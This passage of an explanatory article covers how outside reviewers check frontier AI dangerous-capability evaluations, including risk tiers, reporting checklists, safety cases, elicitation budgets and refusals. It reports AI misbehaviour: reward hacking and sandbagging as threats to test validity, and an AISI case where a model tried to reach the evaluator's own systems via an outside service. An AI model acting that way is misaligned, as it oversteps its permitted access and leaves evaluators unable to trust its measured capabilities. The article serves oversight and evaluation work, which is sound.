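# How Outside Reviewers Check Dangerous-Capability Evaluations, and When Results for One AI Model Can Be Applied to Another

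## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and why outsiders need to check them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and often during training and after release. They use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it.

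Most of the testing falls into four domains. Chemical and biological weapons tests measure how much real help a model gives to someone trying to produce or spread a dangerous agent. Developers usually group these weapons under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI gives biology priority in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) because the potential harm is greater, and notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Cyber offence covers finding and exploiting software flaws and, in the most advanced cases, running whole attacks without a person in charge. Automated AI research concerns models that could take over the work of the people who improve AI models, which could bring on all the other dangers sooner. Loss of control is the possibility that a model evades the people who are supposed to direct, correct or shut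 it down. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's document also list harmful manipulation, which both companies still treat as exploratory.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from the major developers, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year of work. In the cheapest tests, a model answers a set of questions and another model marks the answers against a rubric written by human experts. In agent tasks, evaluators use software to give the model tools, then set it a problem with several steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts also probe models by hand. In human uplift studies, researchers compare what people achieve with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. A light automated round takes a few days, while a full round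 with experts or human subjects can take several weeks. Models have changed a great deal since the paper was written, but its advice against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone still applies.

### From a test score to a release decision

Letting a model attempt a real attack would be dangerous, so evaluators test it on stand-in tasks, and the developer bases its release decision on a series of inferences. The developer infers the model's capability from its test score, then assigns the model to a risk tier, a level of capability or risk that the developer has defined in advance and that determines which safeguards the model needs. It uses the tier to decide whether, how and to whom to release the model. Often the developer also argues that the conclusion holds for another model it has not fully tested, such as a newer or smaller relative.

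Each of these inferences can fail while the others hold. A high score on questions about pathogens may reflect general knowledge of microbiology, and a high score on flag-finding exercises may reflect skill at puzzles, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers. A low score may also mislead if the testers did too little elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) or ran the model in a poor harness (the prompts, tools and control software around it). Inferring a tier from a capability requires an account of how harm would come about, and tests that cover that account. The AI Security Institute found that performance differed greatly between areas of cyber security, so a weak result in one area revealed little about the others.

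When Google decides whether to release a model in a given tier, it also weighs facts unrelated to the model's score: how many people will get access, how well the safeguards work, and what other publicly available models can already do. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google counts the added risk of its own release as low. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it judges that the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and that the gain could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk.

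Many evaluations are easier than the real task. If a model fails the easier version after a serious effort at elicitation, it probably cannot do the real task, but passing does not show that it can. OpenAI therefore uses some evaluations to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but does not treat a pass as proof that it has. It also regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Much therefore depends on rule-out claims, which are claims that a model has *not* reached a given tier.

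On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy, for its Astra model. The announcement followed several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and placed Astra at that level. Its *Path to Astra* said that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find unreported flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Readers can follow the order of events from such announcements, but they would need to see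 the evidence to judge whether it justified the rating.

### Risk tiers and alert thresholds

To avoid discovering only after release that a model has reached a tier, some developers set a lower alert threshold that triggers closer assessment. Google uses the term "alert threshold", OpenAI has something similar, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a looser trigger. The table shows one chemical or biological tier from each company.

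| Developer | Example of a risk tier | What triggers a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Non-novel" weapons: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No fixed score. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public |
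| OpenAI | Tier 2 of 3: the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Scores on proxy tests, fixed beforehand, which indicate that the model may have reached a tier |
| Google | "CBRN uplift level 1": the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | An alert threshold, drawing on test results and expert assessment, which flags that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment |

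These tiers look similar but are not interchangeable. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, Google compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic names no baseline for this threshold. Google defines its tier by expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to cause it, while OpenAI defines its tier by what a novice could do. The same test results could therefore put a model above one company's threshold and below another's.

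A developer may also have to do little when its model crosses an alert threshold. Google will assess how close the model is to the tier and draw up a response plan, but if it finds the risk acceptable and the tier still distant, the plan may consist only of updating the alert threshold. Anthropic no longer fixes decisive tests in advance. It says it cannot currently specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This leaves room for judgement where fixed tests might go out of date, but outsiders have no agreed score to check against and must assess the argument itself.

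The policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI keeps two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has numbered tiers, meets legal requirements, and the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) supplies the labels "High" and "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the older framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anyone checking a tier has to know which version the developer applied.

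### Legibility

Legibility here means how well an outsider can follow and check the steps from test results to a conclusion about risk. Results can be public without being legible. OpenAI recently published figures on how its models have improved in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and proposed the measure as a basis for industry-wide capability limits. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek outlet InfoCom that relays a TechCrunch report, the figures come from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them.

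In the opposite case, the report stays confidential and the public never sees the underlying evidence, but an auditor with no stake in the answer does. Anthropic provides for this in the external review of its Risk Reports, which set out its models' risks every three to six months. Reviewers receive the text with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights, and then publish their own commentary on the quality of the reasoning.

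Anthropic has also written something close to a test for legibility. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This is a good test because it depends on whether readers can judge the conclusions, not on how many pages are released. However, the company's own officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with oversight powers) decide whether a report meets the description, and a full external review is mandatory only if the report also covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

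### Why outsiders need to check

The developer gains from a favourable result. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk for that reason alone, so a successful rule-out claim spares the company the cost and delay of further safeguards. The people who approve the claim usually work for the company or sit on its board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may review and oversee its determinations.

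None of this proves that the results are skewed. OpenAI put Astra in the highest tier when a lower one would have been more convenient, and it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards. But outsiders can't tell from a favourable result alone whether the developer was careful.

Much of the information needed to tell them apart is confidential, often for good reason, because it includes trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more cannot solve this by itself, since the material needs expert interpretation as well as protection. It points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. It also objects to companies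 "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. Some of its authors work at organisations that are paid to test models, so they have an interest too, but readers can confirm the complaint about missing test conditions by looking at a few published reports.

Customers, investors, insurers and regulators rely on the conclusions of these evaluations. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, developers' own frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the document that California law requires and as a summary of the one required under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

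The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code is a voluntary document, written by independent experts, that helps developers comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers that sign the Code can demonstrate compliance by following it, while others must do so another way. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns the few companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code.

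### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "third-party assessment" for several activities that are used to answer different questions. An outside evaluator, such as the AI Security Institute, can test the model with methods it chooses and may find a capability that the developer missed.

An outsider can instead review the developer's evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to do this. Reviewers may rerun the developer's tests, which tends to expose coding errors and results that depend on the wording of a prompt. They may examine the design of the tests on paper, which can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing but will miss faults that appear only when someone runs it. Or they may trace the whole argument from results to deployment decision, which the other two methods don't cover, and look for unstated assumptions and claims that go beyond the data.

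Auditing compliance means checking whether a company followed its own rules or the law. Anthropic commissions such a review about once a year, and it covers procedure but not "substantive outcomes". A company could therefore pass even if it had put a model in the wrong tier. The term "auditing" is not used consistently, though. Brundage and colleagues use it for a much broader exercise that includes both verifying safety claims and assessing the whole company against outside standards. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, might do any of this work.

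The Forum also lists a service in which developers hire outside specialists to design tests in fields where the developers lack expertise, or to help during busy periods. This is hardly a check, and it may be all that an outside firm named in a safety report did.

### The case for keeping assessment inside

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement a developer's internal processes and "do not replace" them. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them. Few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and it has no technical standards yet. Repeating a developer's tests in full also takes a great deal of time and computing power and may expose trade secrets. The Forum represents the companies being assessed, but independent bodies accept much of this. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for its tests to certify a model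 as safe, and it also described its work as a complement to the developers' own. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and judge the upper two infeasible for now. The highest level would rule out material deception by the company.

People disagree about who should decide what outside reviewers examine, though hardly anyone proposes that developers stop testing their own models. In the Forum's account, developers "may engage" assessors when, and in as much depth as, the developers expect to be useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and to change the scope of their work as problems emerge. If a developer invites an assessor to examine one sound test, the assessor can truthfully report that the test is sound, but nobody outside will learn about the tests the developer did not offer for review.

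## What an evaluation report must contain for an outsider to check it

An outsider who cannot run a model has to judge its tests from what the developer writes about them. Developers usually publish their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, when they release the model. Three schemes set out what evaluators should report, each for a different reader.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist of 28 criteria, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Anyone can use it to grade a public report, but it covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological capabilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside evaluators in any field. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose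 AI Models* agree in Commitment 7 to send a Model Report to the EU AI Office, which assesses their compliance.

### Ten items and the errors they expose

A reader first needs to know the exact claim, because a score can support one claim and not another. OpenAI separates three kinds of claim: that a model can do a task when evaluators try hard to draw out its best performance, that its safeguards withstand an attack, and that it outperforms another model under the same conditions. Running two models in the same plain harness makes the comparison fair but may understate what both can do. A reader who knows that a test was designed for comparison can object when a developer uses it to rule out a capability. McCaslin and colleagues also want the developer to describe the threat by naming the type of attacker, the type of weapon, and the capability that would help.

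The task content shows whether the test measures that capability. A benchmark on "bioweapons knowledge" might test recall of textbook facts or the ability to produce a workable plan, and one sample question with its answer can show which. The report should also give the number of questions, because a short test gives a noisy score. Under STREAM, the developer picks the sample and explains how typical it is. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for a company to show only favorable ones.

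The report must identify the exact version of the model tested, because a developer may test an early version and release a later, stronger one. It must also state which tools the model had and which safeguards were active. With safeguards on, a model may score low only because it refused to answer, and a user who later gets around the safeguards will find it more capable than the score suggests. Testing without safeguards can also understate what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that stopped the refusals had also damaged its performance. They recommend testing models both with and without safeguards.

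A report should state the model's budget, including the number of attempts, the time, the money and the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Otherwise, a reader could conclude that the model lacked an ability when it only needed a larger budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a result a lower bound if the score is still rising at the largest budget they tried. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. The report should also describe the elicitation in more detail than "We used custom fine-tuning." If it gives the training data, the prompts, the harness and the hours of work, a specialist can judge whether the effort was half-hearted and whether a determined attacker would do better.

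Readers can learn little from a score of 60% unless they know how people do on the same test. If the experts who provide this human baseline have little time or no reason to try hard, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. When a developer compares its model only with earlier ones, each release looks like a small step, and readers lose sight of how capable the models have become.

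Marking can also hide or exaggerate a capability. A rigid answer key may reject a correct answer in unusual units, while a model that marks answers may give higher marks to models from its own family. Reports therefore need to state who or what marked the answers and how often the markers agreed. An average can hide a single run with dangerous output, so McCaslin and colleagues consider the mean and the maximum the most useful figures in most cases. They also require reports to give the number of runs and a margin of error.

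Validity checks look for faults in the test and in the model's behaviour during it, and OpenAI lists five. Reward hacking (gaining credit through a shortcut) and contamination (finding the answers in training data or online) raise scores. Refusals, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and broken problems usually lower them. The causes of low scores matter most when a report is used to rule out a dangerous capability, because any of them could make a dangerous model look harmless.

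Finally, the report must state what score would have changed its conclusion. Otherwise, a developer can look at the results and then decide that they are not worrying. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what evidence would have led to a different verdict and whether they shared that statement with anyone beforehand. In their hypothetical example, a company gives the British and American government institutes a list of five conditions and treats the model as a greater concern if at least three hold.

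### Where the three schemes differ

| Item | OpenAI's playbook | STREAM | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which of the three kinds of claim the test supports | Capability and threat, including the type of attacker | Detailed justification for accepting the risk, with safety margins |
| Task content | Enough detail to show which skills the test exercises | Number and type of questions, and one example with an answer | Description of tests and tasks, and at least five random samples per evaluation |
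| Model version | Model and reasoning setting | Exact version, and whether it is the released one | All versions on the market, with scores across versions |
| Tools and safeguards | Both, plus the harness | Both, plus any attempts to get round the safeguards | Comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Limits on time or tokens, for full credit | No separate entry, but the resources of the evaluation teams |
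| Elicitation | Harness choices, and how closely the test reflects the claim | List of methods, in great detail for full credit | Description of the elicitation |
| Human baseline | No entry | Participants, scores and conditions, or reasons for having none | Comparison with human scores "where applicable" |
| Scoring | Only for comparisons between models | Answer key, markers and their level of agreement | Description of the scoring |
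| Validity checks | Search for all five hazards, and their effect on the score | Checks on marking, refusals and changes in test conditions | No separate entry, though the Code sets quality standards for the tests |
| Score that would change the conclusion | No entry | Required, with whether the developer registered it in advance | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

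OpenAI's list covers how a score was produced well but offers little on what the score means, perhaps because it is written for outside evaluators, who measure capabilities but do not usually assign tiers. An evaluator could follow the whole list and still leave readers unsure whether a score of 40% is alarming. STREAM fills that gap, but it has no criterion for reward hacking, contamination or sandbagging. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a clear account of a badly flawed test, though that account would at least give readers what they need to find the flaw.

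The EU scheme requires the most disclosure, but mainly to a regulator. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. Companies have to publish only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Office does not always see the test results before release either. If it considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must first send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but this version may not include the test results.

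### The inability argument

A developer can supply all ten items and still not explain why the score supports the verdict. A developer can explain this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other hazardous industries have since adopted them.

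The type of argument that fits a rule-out claim is an inability argument: the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one as a list of "red lines", with evidence that the model crosses none of them. A month later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published the first detailed template, which covers cyber attacks, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They credit this type of argument to an earlier paper by Clymer and colleagues.

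The template consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the model. An argument explains why narrower claims together establish a broader one, and evidence directly supports the narrowest claims.

1. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into claims about known and new kinds of attack. It then divides the known attacks into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
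2. The developer replaces the claim about real infrastructure with one about flag-finding exercises. The substitution works only if the exercises resemble the real task and the pass mark separates non-experts from apprentices. This condition becomes a "side-claim", which needs evidence of its own, such as experiments with people at both levels.
3. The developer runs the exercises and reports that the model scored below the apprentice level. A further side-claim states that neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging explains the low score.

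Goemans and colleagues also record "defeaters", which are known ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluators may choose exercises that the model does badly on, or a hostile state may have better data for fine-tuning than the testers had. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step in the argument instead of disputing the whole verdict. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template treats every claim as simply true or false, and that nobody can prove the list of scenarios is complete.

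Researchers at the AI Security Institute later sketched a "control" argument for models that could do harm if their safeguards did not prevent it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both referred to safety cases in their frameworks. Specialists in safety assurance, the field the idea comes from, have been more critical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the cyber template supports its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument. The evidence consists of plans to watch for such attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline, but it includes no argument that these steps would happen in time. Goemans and colleagues themselves list as a defeater that harm could come faster than anyone could respond.

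Feakins and colleagues also object more broadly that AI developers mostly test a finished model and report that they found nothing alarming. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they took throughout its design, with tests as one part of the case. Tests of the finished model are the natural evidence for the narrow claim that it lacks a capability, but a developer that had also kept hazardous material out of the training data could offer a second reason to believe a low score.

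Some AI researchers doubt the value of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence from the start of development, but concede that badly made ones become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

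### One rule-out claim, reported twice

Suppose a developer's Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and the developer releases a model called K with this statement: "We tested K for biological risk. It has not reached Tier 2." A reviewer learns what the company decided and can hold the company to that decision later, but cannot tell whether the decision was right. K may have scored far below untrained people, or it may have refused every question.

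Now suppose that the developer reports all ten items.

| Item | What the developer reports about K |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under strong elicitation, K is worse than virologists at working out why an experiment failed. The company infers that K does not give novices meaningful help |
| Task content | 120 open questions, each about a failed virology experiment, with one printed in full except for the name of the virus |
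| Model version | The released version and a helpful-only version of it |
| Tools and safeguards | Web search and a code interpreter, with all filters off |
| Budget | Ten runs, with up to 200,000 tokens per question. Doubling the limit on 30 questions did not raise the score |
| Elicitation | Two engineers and a virologist improved the prompts for three weeks on separate practice questions |
| Human baseline | 20 virologists with doctorates averaged 58%, and 20 science graduates without laboratory training averaged 22%. All had internet access but no AI |
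| Scoring | A second model marked the answers. Experts re-marked 60 of them and disagreed on five. The helpful-only version scored 36% (95% confidence interval 31–41%) and the released version 33% |
| Validity checks | Staff read 200 transcripts and found three refusals, no copied answers and no sign of sandbagging |
| Score that would change the conclusion | 50%, which the company lodged with a government institute before the test |

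The reviewer can start with the narrow claim that K scores worse than virologists. The top of K's confidence interval is 41%, nine points below the score that would have changed the verdict. But experts disagreed with five of the 60 marks they checked, or about 8%. If that sample is typical and every error counted against K, its true score could be as high as 49%. The claim would still hold, but by only one point, so the reviewer should ask the experts to re-mark more answers.

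The step from the narrow claim to the tier is much weaker. K scored 14 points higher than graduates with internet access, so a novice using K might well do better than one without it. A 50% threshold suits the question of whether K matches an expert, but Tier 2 is about help for novices. In the cyber template's terms, the side-claim about the pass mark has failed. The company has reported everything a reviewer needs to see that its verdict does not follow. To support that verdict, it would need an uplift study or a good reason to think that help at this level would not rescue a real experiment.

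### What published reports contain

Real reports from 2025 fell between these extremes. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting separately before all three settled any disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They counted 23 criteria. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, a full account of the elicitation and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

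Individual tests scored lower than that combined figure. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The gaps affected how readers would understand the results. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires the model to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated the format but had not warned that it might hide an improvement. In the company's defence, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

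Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of that test.

Three reports are a small sample. They were also among the most detailed available, so the study may make the industry's reporting look better than it was. However, all three came out before STREAM, and the authors have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

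McCaslin and colleagues argued more broadly in August 2025 that many model reports include too little information about how developers ran their tests, what they found and how the results affected their conclusions. Reed and colleagues' findings support this criticism for three leading companies. Those findings mean that readers lacked grounds for accepting the companies' conclusions, though the conclusions may still have been correct.

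Even a complete report is hard to check if the tier is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies in which 12 companies set out their tiers and safeguards, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 54%.

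Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A reviewer cannot check a test result against such a threshold. However, Stelling and colleagues measured whether the policies contained certain commitments, not whether companies kept them, and they compared a young industry with industries that have decades of practice. Anthropic's score also predates its 2026 policy revisions.

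### Secrecy, hazardous detail and cost

Developers have reasons to leave some details out of their reports. OpenAI wants evaluators to supply the details on its list "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". A sample question about modifying a virus, or a description of how testers bypassed the safeguards, might help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues suspect that such concerns, together with the commercial value of elicitation methods, explain some of the gaps they found.

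These concerns apply to only some of the ten items. An attacker gains little from the number of questions, the margin of error or the experts' average score. There are partial solutions for hazardous details. OpenAI itself published a biological test question in 2024 with the sensitive parts removed. Under STREAM, a developer gets credit for a withheld detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. Readers then have to trust the independent body instead of the developer, which is an improvement if that body had enough time and expertise to review the detail properly.

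Some companies, such as Anthropic, judge the evidence as a whole instead of fixing decisive tests, which gives them a different reason not to announce the score that would change their conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that this approach makes it harder to commit to a result beforehand, but they still want developers to publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and to revise it openly if new information comes in. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds for its own use, so publishing them would take little extra work.

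Teams that test models on tight release schedules have limited time and money for reporting. McCaslin and colleagues revised the STREAM criteria after hearing from companies and outside evaluators, and many of the sample answers they wrote took only a few sentences. Human baselines are far more expensive because they require recruiting and paying experts. STREAM lets a developer omit a human baseline if it explains why and offers another point of comparison, such as thresholds from a panel of biosecurity specialists. The EU Code lets smaller companies report in less detail. A developer could reasonably cite cost as a reason to skip a trial with virologists, but not as a reason to leave out which version of the model it tested or how many times it ran the test, since it already has that information.

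## Checking that a test score reflects what the model can do

A full report shows a reviewer how a developer arrived at its score, but the score may still misrepresent what the model can do. Model K's 36% supports a rule-out claim only if a tester who tried harder would have got about the same score. Many faults, such as weak elicitation and reward hacking, can lower or raise a score, and a reviewer needs different records to find each one.

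### Elicitation, harness and budget

To find a model's best performance, the AI Security Institute (AISI) rewords prompts, changes the settings that control how varied the answers are, trains the model further on similar tasks, breaks its safeguards and builds software around it. After its first year, AISI thought it was still far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. Such elicitation can also produce too high a score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, avoids this by choosing and adjusting its harness (the software around the model) on a small set of practice tasks, then scoring the model on a separate, larger set, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

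A reviewer therefore needs a log of what the testers tried, with the practice score after each change. If the last few changes were still raising the score, the testers probably stopped too soon. A reviewer should also look into any score that drops from one model to the next. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 scored 3.46% on a test of telling true protein binders from close lookalikes, while GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had minimal capability on this task. That may be right, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. But poor prompting or refusals could also cause such a drop, and a reviewer would have to read the transcripts to tell.

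The harness matters most in long tasks, which can fill a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary so the model can continue. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, so a tester who left it out would have reported too low a score. OpenAI now asks outside capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding harness. To detect a poor harness, a reviewer needs results from a second harness and transcripts of failed runs. The transcripts show whether the model chose a bad approach or lost track of what it had already done.

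AISI's cyber ranges show how much the token budget can change a result. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. The model must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI counted the steps each model completed. Most models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but two older ones could use only 10 million. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

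According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. There is less evidence for the higher budgets, because for three older models in its published comparison, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Still, no model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens. If testing had stopped at 10 million, every model would have failed, and readers could have wrongly concluded that none was able to finish.

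Larger token budgets also raise success rates on shorter tasks. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

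Larger computing budgets improve scores on only some tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside cyber security, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the published norms and five attempts at each task under each condition. Larger budgets brought substantial gains in mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work. On a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, likewise found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period studied, although that number had grown over time.

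A reviewer can't tell from a single score which of these patterns applies, so they need to see the score plotted against the budget. If the curve levels off, they also need to know why the runs ended, because McFadyen and colleagues point out that a limit on time or turns can produce a false plateau.

Some low token limits are deliberate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI caps its cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over the years, because otherwise the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. At that cap, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human about two hours. At 50 million tokens, AISI's estimate rose to about 14 hours. The lower figure is useful for comparing models over time, but a developer that used it to rule out a capability would understate by a factor of about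 seven how long a task the model can complete.

### Refusals and broken tasks

When SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, examined GPT-5.5 before release, OpenAI switched off the content filters around the model. The model itself still refused often in one of SecureBio's tests of multi-step work. SecureBio corrected the score for refusals and judged the model level with others already on the market, but the refusals limited its analysis. Correcting a score by leaving out the refused tasks assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful when it refuses the most dangerous tasks. A reviewer needs the number of refusals on each task and, ideally, scores from a helpful-only version. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals and used it when the launch version refused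 to answer.

An impossible task also counts as a failure for the model. OpenAI lists missing files, unreliable services and wrong answer keys among the usual causes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test systems, setting off a security alert. If the model had given up, the error would have drawn less attention. Reviewers need to look most closely at tasks that no one has ever solved. They can ask for evidence that each task is solvable, either a worked solution that runs in the same environment or a record of a person or model who succeeded.

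Even a sound task can fail to test the intended skill. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint (a version saved at a later stage of development) solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A reviewer with a record of where each failed run stopped would have had reason not to rely on the first result.

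### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, differs from the faults described so far because it comes from the model rather than the testers or the test. Better tools or a bigger budget may not fix it. AISI has found that models can sometimes sandbag when testers prompt them to. It is harder to determine whether they do so unprompted.

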